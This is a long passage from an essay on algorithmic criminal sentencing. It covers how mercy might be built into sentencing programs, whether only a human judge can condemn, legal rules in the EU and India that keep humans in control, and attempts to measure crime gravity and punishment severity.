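Legislatures could tell judges how to consider mercy without making it automatic. In *Showing Mercy Through a Presumption of Retribution*, McLeod proposes that the judge first identify the deserved sentence, which stands unless the defendant offers persuasive evidence for mercy. A statute could list relevant facts, such as remorse, efforts to repair the harm, or a child's terminal illness. McLeod warns against trying to make the list complete, partly because the same fact may favour mercy in one case and not in another, as particularists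 would expect. A defendant could appeal if the judge refused to consider mercy at all, but appeal courts would rarely overturn a judge's decision to grant or deny it.

Setting the deserved sentence before considering mercy helps answer the childless second driver's complaint that a longer sentence would place more blame on her. If the court announces the same deserved sentence for both women, then takes a year off one for a stated reason unrelated to guilt, it blames them equally. A program could print the deserved sentence and the reduction separately.

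However, writing mercy into a rule may change what mercy is. *Mercy, Crime Control & Moral Credibility* argues that an institution for mercy leads offenders to expect it and gives them a right to it, although mercy is supposed to be relief they have no right to. Tasioulas offers a way around this. He thinks a judge can have a duty to show mercy while the offender has only a right to argue for it, because the judge has to risk being wrong about whether the offender's remorse is sincere and the account of their upbringing is true.

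Tasioulas also sees a use for rules where justice and mercy are incommensurable. A judge may then properly choose either, so an offender may learn that a more compassionate judge in the next courtroom would have given her a much lighter sentence. Legal rules could settle such cases, but he worries that they would force some judges to act against their moral character. A sentencing program presumably has no moral character to protect, so this reason for leaving the choice open applies only to human judges.

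### Dagan and Baron's two kinds of mercy

*The Compassionate Computer* (Dagan and Baron, 2023) is the fullest attempt to fit mercy into automated sentencing. It distinguishes justice mercy, which is leniency for a reason that bears on what is fair, from pure mercy, which departs from justice and which the offender has no right to. It also distinguishes two kinds of algorithm. A deductive algorithm applies rules written in advance, such as those in Robinson's draft guidelines. An inductive algorithm finds patterns in past decisions, as Chiao's would.

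They argue that a deductive algorithm can handle justice mercy as long as it reduces to a calculation connected with proportionality. Their example is an offender who would suffer unusually badly from the punishment. If the deserved sentence is 24 months and an illness makes each month in prison 1.5 times as hard to bear, the program can divide 24 by 1.5 and impose 16 months, which is as severe for this offender as 24 would be for a healthy one. If prison is a quarter harder for the driver because she is separated from her child, her 24 months become 19.2.

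Once somebody has measured the extra hardship, the sentence is easy to calculate, and the program would produce 16 months whether the reduction is called mercy or justice. Philosophers may still disagree about which it is. Tasioulas counts serious illness as a ground for mercy and not as a change in what the offender deserves, while a defender of equity could say that the shorter term is the just one.

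Pure mercy is harder because, as Dagan and Baron describe it, it is unpredictable. They conclude that it can enter mainly through an inductive algorithm, and that this holds at least to some extent even for theories that allow mercy to depart from equal treatment. The attraction, as with Chiao's proposal, is that a program might find a pattern that the judges cannot explain. But an inductive algorithm works by finding what is predictable, so it is a strange tool for something defined by its unpredictability.

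### A hundred like offenders

Suppose 100 offenders have identical records and each deserves 24 months. Judges imprison 95 for the full term and spare the other five completely.

If judges show mercy to five offenders in every 100, and the records don't distinguish those five from the rest, a program that predicts judges' decisions is right most often when it never predicts mercy. It gets 95 cases right, and if it spared any one offender, there would be a 19 in 20 chance that the judge had not. The designer could give more weight to failing to show mercy than to showing it wrongly. But the program would still spare no one until that error counted more than 19 times as much as the other, and then it would spare all 100, so no weighting would make it spare only five.

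A program that predicts the average sentence gives everyone (95 × 24 + 5 × 0) ÷ 100 = 22.8 months.

| Who decides | Sentences | Offenders spared | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 24 months for 95, none for 5 | 5 | 2,280 |
| Most accurate yes-or-no predictor | 24 months for all | 0 | 2,400 |
| Predictor of the average | 22.8 months for all | 0 | 2,280 |
| Lottery with a 5 per cent chance | 24 months or none | about 5 | about 2,280 |

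The model that predicts the average sentence imposes exactly as much total prison time as the judges did, but it replaces five acts of mercy with a reduction of about five weeks for everyone. A small reduction for everyone is closer to parsimony than to mercy, and Menashe says that his argument for mercy is not a call for generally lenient sentencing.

Real records contain more detail, which helps the program. Suppose ten of the 100 are the only carers of small children, and judges spared four of those ten and one of the other 90. The yes-or-no predictor still predicts prison for everyone, since even a carer is more likely than not to go to prison. But the predictor of the average now predicts 14.4 months for carers and about 23.7 for the others. It has learned something about mercy, but this is a general reason for leniency that a drafter could now write into a statute. Dagan and Baron's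 proposal therefore works best on mercy that follows a pattern, which is also where an inductive algorithm is least needed once someone has found the pattern.

The five may also have differed in ways that the records left out. *Man and machine* (2026) observes that judges may use details of a case that an algorithm never receives. One offender might have apologised convincingly to the shop assistant in court. The judge would then have had a reason for mercy, and a program might learn it from a fuller record. The numbers show only that a program cannot reproduce mercy when the reasons for it are missing from its data.

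### Would a lottery be merciful?

A program could match the judges' rate by giving each offender a one-in-20 chance of release. It would agree with the judges in about 90.5 cases out of 100, compared with 95 for the predictor that always predicts no release. The designer would also have to add the random draw from outside the objective function, because V gives identical cases identical scores and so cannot determine which of them should get release.

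The lottery would free about as many people as the judges did, and prejudice would not affect who was freed. Tasioulas would still deny that it was merciful, because on his account leniency counts as mercy only if it comes from concern for the offender's plight. The draw would use none of the facts that might move someone to pity an offender, so the driver with a child would have the same chance as the driver without one.

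Markel argued that systems that leave sentences to judges allow three kinds of error. A sentence can be discriminatory, arbitrary or random if it depends, for example, on race, the offender's name or a coin flip, respectively. Hessick replies that flipping a coin is incompatible with discretion, which means choosing by judgement and principle. Judges with discretion may produce results that look random to an outsider, but that doesn't show they chose at random. Judges and a lottery could free the same number of offenders, though only the judges would have considered whom to free.

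One defence of the lottery is that compassion could motivate the decision to hold it. A legislature might pity all 100 offenders but free only five, chosen by lot, because it fears that freeing all of them would encourage crime. The motive would be merciful, but the five would owe their freedom to luck. Drawing lots makes more sense among offenders who already have strong grounds for mercy that are incommensurable with the case for punishing them. It would at least stop the result from depending on which judge they got.

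### How people show mercy now

In a February 2026 lecture, the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez argued that mercy would be far harder to automate than the rest of judgement, because it is undeserved by definition and legal rules cannot fully explain it (UConn School of Law, *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). His earlier paper with Henderson, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), went further and held that automating mercy is impossible even in principle, because mercy depends on a judge who could one day be in the defendant's position.

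The absence of a rule is not enough to support the 2026 claim, because a learning program does not need one. The example of the 100 offenders suggests a better reason, that the data may contain no pattern to learn. Current systems may also fail to take pity into account when told to. In an experiment described in *Judge AI* (2026), telling GPT to consider sympathy produced no significant difference between sympathetic and unsympathetic defendants.

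These arguments compare machines with merciful judges, who may be rare. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, reports a discussion in November 2025 between two American federal judges, Stephanos Bibas and Richard Sullivan. Bibas complained that sentencing had already become "mechanistic" and that mercy was now mostly up to prosecutors during plea negotiations. Sullivan thought limits on judges' mercy were proper because the US Constitution gives the president the power to pardon. On Sullivan's view, a program could calculate sentences with no mercy term, and an elected official could show mercy afterwards.

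Past practice suggests that mercy might not stay outside the calculation. In colonial America, when the law prescribed death for every felony, juries often convicted people of lesser offences to save them, a practice known as "pious perjury". Tasioulas sees something similar in courts that stretch defences such as diminished responsibility to reach a humane result. If a program had no place for mercy, the people who enter the facts could supply it by recording a smaller role in the robbery or a less dangerous gun. That leniency would be harder to see and check than mercy entered openly.

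Human mercy has often been uneven. The historian Douglas Hay argued that the propertied class in eighteenth-century England used pardons to make a brutal criminal code tolerable and to display its own power. Tasioulas doubts that this discredits mercy as a value, because pardons could hardly have won people's loyalty unless they already valued mercy. Still, a practice that responds to a real value can favour the wrong people.

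Recent research points to uneven leniency too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that small formulas could capture most of the decisions of the judges it examined, but that in some cases judges differed substantially and treated similar defendants unequally. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) discusses a study of Virginia judges who received risk scores. The judges relied on the scores less over time, and they considered age, gender and race as well as the risk of reoffending. Following the scores strictly would have lengthened young defendants' sentences relative to other people's, so the judges had apparently been lenient towards the young. The same freedom to depart from the scores allowed leniency for youth, which many people would defend, and leniency by race, which almost nobody would. Neither paper separates mercy from a judge's other reasons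 for leniency, so they are better evidence of unequal treatment in general than of unequal mercy.

If judges show mercy unevenly, a program trained on their sentences could extend the disparity to offenders they did not spare. Suppose the 100 like offenders belong to two groups of 50, and judges spare four people in one group and one in the other. If the program can identify the groups, even through a proxy such as neighbourhood, it will predict an average sentence of about 22.1 months for the first group and 23.5 for the second. Because judges spared three more people in the first group, every member of that group would get a sentence about six weeks shorter than members of the other, in this batch of cases and in later ones. A program without a mercy term would treat the groups equally, but it would send all five offenders the judges spared to prison for two years.

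## The objection that only a person may pass sentence

Suppose a program could meet all the earlier objections. It weighs the facts as well as the best judge, shows mercy when a good judge would, and finds that the getaway driver should go to prison for 12 months. Some philosophers and lawyers would still object to letting it sentence her. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that the common defence of human judgement, that humans catch mistakes a machine would miss, gets weaker as machines improve. This is a reason to want an objection that would apply even if the machine chose the right sentence.

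### Punishment as a message

The American philosopher Joel Feinberg gave the best-known account of punishment as condemnation in *The Expressive Function of Punishment* (1965). He called punishment "a conventional device for the expression of attitudes of resentment and indignation". He also thought that condemnation has practical uses. For example, if a pilot fires on another country's planes over international waters, his own government can disavow the attack by punishing him. A state that leaves a serious crime unpunished may seem to accept what the criminal did.

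The amount of punishment is part of its message. Robert Nozick wrote that the message to the offender is "this is how wrong what you did was". If the driver gets 12 months and the gunman gets six years, the difference shows how the community compares the wrongness of what they did.

The philosopher Antony Duff argues in *Punishment, Communication, and Community* (2001) that punishment should communicate with the offender as well as express disapproval. Communication, unlike expression, requires someone who can understand the message and answer it. Duff sees the criminal court as calling a fellow citizen to account, and punishment as a kind of secular penance. The burdens of punishment should make the offender think about the wrong and give her a way to show she is sorry. The court hopes she will repent, but it must leave her free to disagree.

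On Feinberg's account, the driver's sentence can express disapproval only if somebody disapproves of the robbery. On Duff's account, the driver also needs reasons she can understand and someone she can reply to. A program that nobody can explain gives her no reasons to argue with, even if its sentence is correct.

### Judge Judy and Judge Joe

The philosopher Isaac Taylor applied the idea of condemnation to algorithms in a 2023 article in *Criminal Justice Ethics*. He imagines two judges. Judge Judy considers all the relevant factors and decides each sentence herself. Judge Joe always follows the recommendation of a program called ProTRACTOR and never uses his own judgement. The program is as good as Judy at finding the right sentence.

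Taylor thinks that Joe's courtroom lacks something valuable. When Judy gives a robber a sentence near the top of the legal range, she implies that his crime was worse than those of robbers who got shorter sentences. Joe's sentences don't imply this, because he has not considered why one robber should get a longer sentence than another.

Taylor bases this argument on a distinction from the philosopher Gary Watson. People are accountable for an action if others may praise or blame them for it. They are also its author if it reflects their own values and others can ask them to justify it. Taylor claims only that Joe is not the author of his sentences. Joe did decide to rely on ProTRACTOR and must answer for that decision. But if the program had a racial bias that nobody could have detected in advance, its biased sentences would not reflect his values.

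Taylor says that people who reject Feinberg's theory can accept his argument. Feinberg's critics object that a state could condemn offenders with a public statement, without making them suffer in prison. Condemnation may therefore be too weak a reason to imprison anyone. But someone who justifies prison in another way, such as by the crimes it prevents, can still value a judge's condemnation at sentencing, because it adds little or no hardship.

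### Meaningful public control

Joe could make his sentences his own by treating the program's figure as one consideration among others, and adopting it only when he understood and agreed with it. Taylor calls this "meaningful judicial control", adapting a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. He doubts that courts could achieve it reliably because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's recommendations too much. Even a judge with full power to overrule the program might rarely do so.

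In the weapons debate, some writers argue that the commander need not be in control, because designers and regulators can exercise control earlier. Taylor thinks the people who build a sentencing program could similarly condemn offenders through it. If they design it to give armed robbers twice as long as unarmed ones, they have expressed a view about weapons. But a programmer at a private company has no authority to condemn anyone on the community's behalf. Taylor therefore proposes a condition of "meaningful public control", under which people with standing to act for the political community must have meaningful control over sentencing decisions. Judges have this standing, and members of a public agency could have it too.

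The condition affects how a designer may build the objective function V. A formula can meet it fairly easily. If legislators enact the weight on mercy, they have decided how much the driver's child should count and can defend their decision to voters. In machine learning, no programmer chooses the values that determine the recommendations, so Taylor thinks public control may require ways to explain how the program works. Chiao's proposed model is a harder case than most, because judges with full public authority passed every sentence in its records, but none of them decided the driver's sentence.

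Taylor considers whether a program could speak for the public just because its sentences match widely held convictions. David Miller argues that members of a like-minded group can share responsibility for what the group does. Taylor answers that such responsibility concerns who should bear the gains and losses from an action. It might show that taxpayers should compensate the driver for a wrong sentence, but it would not make the sentence the public's own decision.

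A private company could still write the program, as long as democratic bodies kept effective control over it. Taylor expects this to require strict specifications, since a company's financial interests may differ from the public's values. If the company kept its method secret, as the maker of COMPAS does, officials would struggle to show that they had control.

### Can Judge Joe condemn anyone?

Ryberg has replied to Taylor that Joe's courtroom may lack nothing that Judy's has. Suppose Judy and Joe each tell the driver that she did wrong and must go to prison for 12 months because of it. The driver, the shop assistant and the public would hear the same condemnation from both judges, so Taylor has to explain why only Judy's is genuine.

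Ryberg argues that Judy's feelings cannot be the explanation. Judges probably deal with many petty thefts and traffic offences without much emotion, while Joe has heard the facts of the robbery and may strongly disapprove of it. Ryberg also doubts that a sentence has to come from the judge's own reasoning and values. In some countries the law fixes the fine for minor shoplifting, and some American states require long sentences for repeat offenders under "three strikes" laws that many judges have opposed. It would be odd to say that judges who impose these penalties do not condemn the offenders.

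Mandatory penalties show that the judge need not choose the amount, but they are compatible with Taylor's principle of public control. When the law fixes a fine, legislators have decided how severely to condemn the offence, and they have at least as good a claim as a judge to act for the community. Mandatory penalties therefore support the use of a formula that legislators have enacted more than the use of a learned model.

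Ryberg also imagines a president who apologises to a minority group for the state's past misconduct and offers its members compensation. Because the right amount is complicated to work out, the government leaves the calculation to an algorithm, perhaps one developed by a private firm. He finds it very hard to believe that this would undermine the apology. The comparison works well for condemning what the driver did, but less well for expressing how wrong it was, because compensation can measure what the victims lost, while the length of a sentence is supposed to express how seriously the community takes the crime.

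Even so, Joe might be sincere when he says that the robbery deserves 12 months. If he knows that ProTRACTOR's sentences reliably match the seriousness of crimes, he has good evidence for it. He could believe the program the way patients believe diagnoses they could not have made themselves. But if the driver asked him why she deserved 12 months and not nine, he could not tell her.

Ryberg also questions whether the sentencing process needs to condemn at all. A conviction may already condemn the offender, and on Feinberg's theory the punishment does too. Anyone who values condemnation for its good effects would need evidence that a judge's own reasoning adds to them, and Ryberg points out that Taylor offers none. One of Feinberg's examples suggests that it may add little. In it, a country whose planes came under fire wants to see the pilot punished, and probably does not care how his government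 worked out the length of his sentence.

### Judges who could stand trial

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson base their objection on equality between judge and judged. They argue that in a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision themselves, a principle they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts the driver could one day be a defendant, and knowing this should make the juror think "there but for the grace of God go I", whereas a program does not face that possibility. They add, in an aside about science fiction, that courts will be ready for robot judges when they also have robot defendants. Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later built their argument against automating mercy on role-reversibility.

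Their main example is the jury, which suits their argument better than a professional judge does. The state can prosecute a judge, but few judges have much in common with a 24-year-old who drove a getaway car, and the remote possibility of standing trial themselves may have little influence on how they sentence her.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. A democracy may need it while humans judge, but be able to achieve the same ends in other ways under AI judges. Restraint could be one of those ends. Legislators who set a sentencing program's penalties would have to live under them, as would their families. But they would choose the penalty for robbery without facing the driver, so they might feel less of the sympathy that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson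 hope for.

### The duty to give reasons

Courts usually have to explain their decisions, as section 3553(c) requires of American federal judges. The Brazilian lawyer Northon Salomão De Oliveira argues that this duty limits how far courts may automate. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *De Oliveira on the AI Judge and the Future of Judicial Power* (2026), he regards giving reasons as part of what makes a decision judicial. In his view, a court can bind the parties only if a human judge has written a justification for the particular case and can defend it, and if others can review it. He argues that statistical systems cannot supply such a justification, however accurate they are on average, because they produce correlations. He would let courts use programs that support a judge's decision but forbid those that replace the judge.

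A learned model might show the driver that offenders with records like hers usually got 12 months. That is a fact about other people's sentences, and she could reasonably ask what it has to do with what she deserves. Ebrahimi Afrouzi, who defended AI judges against the argument from role-reversibility, argues similarly in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024) that even a program that accurately predicts judgments from correlations lacks the rationale a valid judgment needs.

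The objection has less force against a formula. A program that adds eight months for the gun and subtracts four for the guilty plea can print both figures, and the driver can dispute either. De Oliveira could still object that no judge wrote the reasons for her case. But a judge who applies a mandatory penalty does not write the reasons for its length either, and courts accept such sentences as valid.

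Chiao answers that human judges may not be very transparent either. As with bias, he compares algorithms with existing criminal courts, which already have serious problems with transparency. Thomsen, who cites Chiao's later chapter on transparency at sentencing, says that people faced with many factors tend to rely on mental shortcuts and rationalise the result afterwards. A judge might settle on 12 months because the driver reminded her of an earlier defendant, then sincerely explain the sentence in two pages about the seriousness of robbery.

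Reasons can be useful even if they do not describe what caused the decision. People who have given a reason often feel bound to act consistently with it. A judge who writes that sole carers deserve some leniency will find it harder to ignore the next defendant's child, even if something else influenced her first decision. An appeal court can also check the reasons against the law, as the High Court did in *Markarian*, without knowing what went on in the judge's mind.

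This defence of human reasons also supports the case for automated sentencing. If written reasons need not reveal how the judge reached the sentence, one program could calculate a 12-month sentence and another could write a justification that the driver could contest and an appeal court could review. Neither program would feel bound by that justification, but a designer could require the system to treat later cases consistently with it. De Oliveira would still insist on a human author, which brings his argument close to Taylor's.

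Ryberg argues in *Sentencing and Algorithmic Transparency* that a commitment to having judges give reasons does not settle how much people need to know about an algorithm. A judge who used the program's figure could give her own reasons for the final sentence without publishing the program's code. The driver might accept this if the judge had thought about the case, but her reasons would be a poor substitute for the code if she had behaved like Joe.

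### What the driver might prefer

The driver may care more about the length of her sentence than about who wrote it. Suppose she deserves 12 months, a program would give her 12, and an ordinary judge would give her 18. To get a person's considered condemnation, she would have to spend six more months in prison and away from her child. Thomsen argues that we have a moral reason to use whichever method comes closest to the just sentence, although other reasons can outweigh it. This choice does not arise in Taylor's case, because he assumes that Judy and ProTRACTOR are equally good. Ryberg points out that Taylor does not say how much the condemnation is worth or how to weigh it against the benefits of using an algorithm.

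Some offenders may also trust a machine more than a judge. Pamela McCorduck, a historian of artificial intelligence, suggested that many members of disadvantaged groups might prefer an impartial computer to a judge who could be prejudiced. An offender who expects contempt from the judge might be relieved to receive a sentence that expresses no human attitude.

But victims and the public also have an interest in who passes sentence. The shop assistant may want a representative of her community to say that the robbers wronged her. In *Navigating the Tension Between the Rule of Law and Judicial Discretion*, Simon (2026) accepts that robots might one day treat all like cases alike, but concludes that this would not justify what would be lost. He thinks that trial judges find practical, fair solutions and help the law to develop, and that people would not generally accept a legal system without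 these benefits. His argument depends partly on what machines will be able to do, since a good enough program might find fair solutions too.

In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested public attitudes in two experiments. Ordinary people saw AI-led proceedings as less fair than human-led ones, but the researchers found they could reduce the gap, for example by giving people a hearing or making the AI's decisions easier to interpret. These results are evidence about whether people would accept an AI judge, but they cannot settle Taylor's question, because people could be content with Joe's courtroom even if its sentences condemned nobody.

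Courts may be able to make sentences fairer and still have a person decide them. Under the proposal in which a judge decides first and sees the program's figure only if it is lower, a judge who had thought about the driver's case would tell her that her sentence had been reduced from 18 months to 12. The judge could also explain why she had lowered the sentence or kept it the same. This would preserve most of what Taylor values, provided that judges did not become careless about their first figure because they expected the program to correct it.

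### Laws that reserve the decision for a judge

The European Union's AI Act (2024) classes as high-risk any AI system intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to the facts of a case. A program that recommended the driver's sentence would be high-risk, but the Act does not ban such programs. Its preamble says that AI may support judges' decision-making but that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity". The preamble explains the law's purpose but does not itself impose a duty.

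The binding articles require that people be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively. Whoever oversees it must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. A person significantly harmed by a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including those that assist courts, can ask for an explanation of the system's role. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the start date for the main high-risk requirements. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems that assist courts.

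India's draft rules are stricter. The Supreme Court of India's *Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, which a court committee published for comment on 3 June 2026, would forbid any court to reach an outcome solely through an algorithm. No AI system could perform sentencing without a human in the loop, and the judge would have to treat its output as advisory and evaluate the question independently. Judges would remain solely accountable for their decisions and could not excuse a bad one by saying that the program was opaque or had invented something.

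The draft also bans risk scores for any purpose in court, so an Indian judge could not consult COMPAS even in the limited ways that Wisconsin allows. The draft is less clear about a model like Chiao's. One regulation permits advisory output on sentencing questions, but another forbids courts to use AI for "dispute-outcome prediction", which the draft does not define. The second regulation might therefore prohibit a program that predicts what sentence a judge would give, even if the first might permit it.

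These regulations also include a presumption in favour of adopting AI responsibly, and they allow it for tasks such as translation, transcription and legal research. But no authority could relax the prohibitions. The regulations will take effect only when the Chief Justice of India, or the chief justice of each High Court for the courts below it, announces a date. In late November 2026, the Hindi-language news outlet Jagran still described them as a draft.

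The two laws would treat Judge Joe differently. He has the power to disregard ProTRACTOR, as the European articles require, though he never uses it. The Indian draft would prohibit what he does, because he never evaluates the sentence independently. That prohibition would be hard to enforce, since Joe and Judy can announce the same sentence in the same words. An appeal court could ask for written reasons, but Joe could have a language model write them.

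## Can the gravity of crimes and the severity of punishments be measured?

Supporters and critics of a formula for proportionality disagree first about measurement. Such a formula needs a scale for the gravity of crimes, a scale for the severity of punishments, and a link that sets how much punishment each level of gravity receives. Researchers have plenty of evidence for the first scale and some for the second, but very little that would determine the link.

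### Asking the public

In *The Measurement of Delinquency* (1964), the criminologists Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang borrowed a technique called magnitude estimation from the psychology of the senses. A psychologist might give one light a brightness of 10 and ask people to rate other lights against it, so a light that looks twice as bright gets 20. Sellin and Wolfgang asked judges, police officers and university students to rate descriptions of 141 offences, and used the ratings to set weights that anyone could add up. A minor injury counted 1, an injury that put someone in hospital 7, and a death 26, so injuries that put four people in hospital, with a total of 28, outweighed one death.

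Wolfgang later directed a much larger study for the US government, the National Survey of Crime Severity. Over six months from July 1977, interviewers told 60,000 adults that stealing a bicycle parked on the street had a seriousness of 10, and asked them to rate other crimes relative to it. Each person rated 25 of the 204 items. Because the scale had no upper limit, Wolfgang, Figlio and colleagues (1985) combined the answers with geometric means in *National Survey of Crime Severity*, to stop a few enormous numbers from dominating. If three people rate a crime at 10, 100 and 1,000, the ordinary average is 370 but the geometric mean is 100.

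The Justice Department's statistical agency published the scores in 1984. These are some of the entries in the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *The Severity of Crime*:

| Crime | Score |
|---|---|
| Bombing a public building, killing 20 people | 72.1 |
| Bombing a public building, killing one person | 43.9 |
| Stabbing someone to death | 35.7 |
| Robbing someone of $1,000 at gunpoint, without injury | 9.7 |
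| Stealing $1,000 of goods from a department store counter | 7.6 |
| Playing truant from school when under 16 | 0.2 |

The order is plausible, and people's ratings reflected the details of each crime. A robbery in which the victim was shot and needed hospital treatment scored 21.0 if the robber took $1,000 and 17.9 if he took $10.

The size of the gaps is much harder to believe. The Bureau of Justice Statistics treats the scores as ratios, so a crime scoring 20 is twice as serious as one scoring 10, and the unit is the theft of one dollar. Taken literally, the scores make stabbing someone to death about 36 times as serious as stealing a dollar. The scores also don't add up the way Sellin and Wolfgang's weights do, since a bomb that kills 20 people scores only 1.6 times as much as one that kills one.

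Small differences in the scores are unreliable too. A bomb that slightly injured one person scored 33.0, but one that slightly injured 20 people scored 30.5. Burning a building scored 24.9 with $100,000 of damage but 22.3 with $500,000. The Bureau suggests that these oddities arose because nobody rated all 204 items. That is likely, so a sentencing program should not make much of the half-point by which selling heroin to dealers outscored a rape that left the victim needing a doctor.

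The scores also differed by whether the husband or the wife was the killer, and this looks less like an accident. A man who stabbed his wife to death scored 39.2, while a woman who stabbed her husband to death scored 27.9. The Bureau thinks people considered how well victims could defend themselves, and some may have imagined a wife whose husband beat her, though the descriptions mentioned no beatings. A program that used these scores as measures of desert would treat a man who killed his wife as having committed a crime 40% more serious than a woman who killed her husband, based on what people in 1977 assumed about marriages.

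### The order people agree on

Paul Robinson, whose draft formula the US Sentencing Commission abandoned in 1986, later studied what ordinary people think offenders deserve. In *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), he and the psychologist Robert Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of crimes by how much punishment each deserved. The crimes ranged from taking two pies home from an all-you-can-eat buffet to kidnapping, raping, torturing and murdering a child.

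Kendall's W, the usual measure of agreement in such a task, is 1 if everyone gives the same order and 0 if there is no agreement. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban (2007), in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice*, report a W of 0.95, about what researchers get when they ask people to compare the brightness of groups of spots. For comparison, they cite 0.52 for travel magazine readers ranking eight destinations, and 0.095 for economists ranking their twenty leading journals. They also cite a 1976 study of six cultures that found general agreement on the ranking of offences.

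The near-unanimity is partly due to how the researchers chose the cases. In *Realism, Punishment, and Reform*, Robinson, Jones and Kurzban (2010) explain that they built the descriptions only from principles they knew almost everyone accepts, such as that hurting a person is worse than damaging property, and that causing harm on purpose is worse than causing it recklessly. They say people would agree less if a thief took the ashes of the car owner's father instead of a clock radio. Their critics Braman, Kahan and Hoffman (2010) quote the passage about the principles in *A Core of Agreement*, and argue that judgements of wrongdoing vary significantly between cultural groups.

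The critics are right that such a study cannot show how often people would agree about cases picked at random from a court's list. But this one did find that people who share the same principles mostly combined them in similar ways when a case involved several at once, which sharing the principles did not guarantee.

Robinson and Kurzban also looked for disagreement and found it easily. Orin Kerr, a law professor who reviewed the work for Jotwell, describes a second set of 12 descriptions that included drunk driving, drugs, prostitution and late-term abortion. People ranked these very differently. Drug offences make up a large share of American federal cases, so a shared ranking of thefts and assaults would give a sentencing program no guidance on many of its cases.

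Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013) also tested the ranking in *Putting Desert in Its Place*. They showed 530 people online pairs of descriptions, drawn from 12 of the original 24, and asked which offender in each pair should get more punishment. They reported a W of 0.88 for Robinson and Kurzban's study, lower than the figure Jones and colleagues give, and 0.84 for the half of their own sample who read the descriptions unchanged.

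The other half read versions in which six of the offenders had, for example, apologised, entered treatment or committed a similar crime before. They agreed with one another almost as well (0.82), but on a different order. Among people who read the originals, 75% thought a man who stole a microwave should get more punishment than one who stole a drill. When the drill thief had already served time for a similar theft, 81% thought the drill thief should get more. In the pairs involving killings, the extra facts changed very little.

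Desert theorists disagree about whether a previous conviction should count at all. But treatment and a vow to reoffend, which also changed respondents' answers, mainly concern future risk. The ranking people agree on may therefore partly reflect a concern with preventing crime. A designer who wanted a score based only on desert could not copy it from a survey that included these facts about the offender.

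### Amounts

The same 530 people then chose a sentence for each offender from 30 options, ranging from no liability to the death penalty. For a case in which a baby died in a car, those who read the original descriptions chose an average of 12 years. The range intended to cover about 95% of answers ran from two weeks in prison to execution. For taking the two pies, that range ran from no liability to four years.

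Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein calculated these ranges from the standard deviation, so they are estimates of the spread, not the highest and lowest answers. A simpler count also shows that answers varied. For each crime except the two mildest and the two gravest, between 9% and 25% of people chose the most popular sentence.

Some of this disagreement may be only about how harsh punishment should be overall. *Disagreements about Justice* (2013) points out that some people favour harsher punishment in general, which hides their agreement with more lenient people about who is more to blame. Suppose one person would give a thief a month, a robber a year and a murderer ten years, and another would triple each sentence. They disagree about every sentence, but a legislature could settle the whole dispute by choosing one general level of punishment. The spread of answers for each crime cannot show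 how much of the disagreement is of this kind.

### Harm to a standard of living

A retributivist may not want to use public opinion as the measure. In *Gauging Criminal Harm* (1991), von Hirsch and the Swedish legal scholar Nils Jareborg proposed measuring a crime's harm by how much it typically lowers the victim's standard of living. They define this standard as the means and abilities, including money, that people ordinarily need for a good life.

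The analyst first identifies which of four interests the crime typically affects: physical integrity, material support and amenity, freedom from humiliation, or privacy and autonomy. She then judges how seriously the crime intrudes on that interest. The gravest harms threaten subsistence, followed by harms to a minimal level of well-being, harms to an adequate level, and harms that affect only comforts beyond that. If the offender risked a harm without causing it, the analyst lowers the grade. She assesses the offender's culpability separately.

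This method's results differ from those of the 1977 survey in places. It gives the same grade for harm to a husband who stabs his wife to death and a wife who stabs her husband to death, because both victims lose the same thing. The public scored a break-in that netted $1,000 at 9.6 for a home and 9.7 for a school. Von Hirsch and Jareborg's method gives a reason to rank the home higher, because a burglar there also invades someone's privacy.

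Unlike a survey, this method lets somebody who rejects a grade say which step went wrong. But it produces rough bands instead of numbers, and it covers only crimes with individual victims, which again leaves out most drug offences. In the getaway driver's robbery, the analyst would have to combine the shop assistant's risk of being shot with his humiliation if the robbers made him kneel at gunpoint. Anyone who thinks those interests are incommensurable will doubt that one grade can cover both.

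### Months served or suffering felt

Von Hirsch later suggested gauging the severity of punishments in a similar way, by the interests they take from a typical offender. On this view, prison is severe because it removes freedom of movement, privacy and most choices about daily life. Courts usually use a cruder measure, the number of months in the sentence.

The law professor Adam Kolber attacked both approaches in *The Subjective Experience of Punishment* (2009). He imagines two offenders, Sensitive and Insensitive, who commit the same crime with the same culpability and serve equal terms in identical prisons. Sensitive lives in torment, while Insensitive finds prison merely unpleasant. If the severity of a punishment depends on how much it hurts, Sensitive is punished more severely, and the court has not achieved the ordinal proportionality it thought it had.

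Dan Markel and Chad Flanders replied in *Bentham on Stilts* (2010) that retributive punishment communicates condemnation through a deprivation everyone can recognise, so the offender's own experience has little bearing on its severity. David Gray argued in *Punishment as Suffering* (2010) that suffering the state does not intend is not part of the punishment. Kolber answered in *Unintentional Punishment* (2012) that a state must justify the harm it knowingly causes, whether or not anyone calls that harm punishment. A private citizen who locked someone in a room could hardly excuse the prisoner's terror by saying he had meant only to confine him.

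Markel and Flanders are more persuasive about what a sentence means to the public. If Sensitive gets nine months and Insensitive a year, the public will probably conclude that Insensitive did something worse. Kolber is more persuasive about how much harm the state may inflict. A designer could respect both points by using the length of a sentence to express blame and setting a separate limit on hardship, but would then need to measure hardship.

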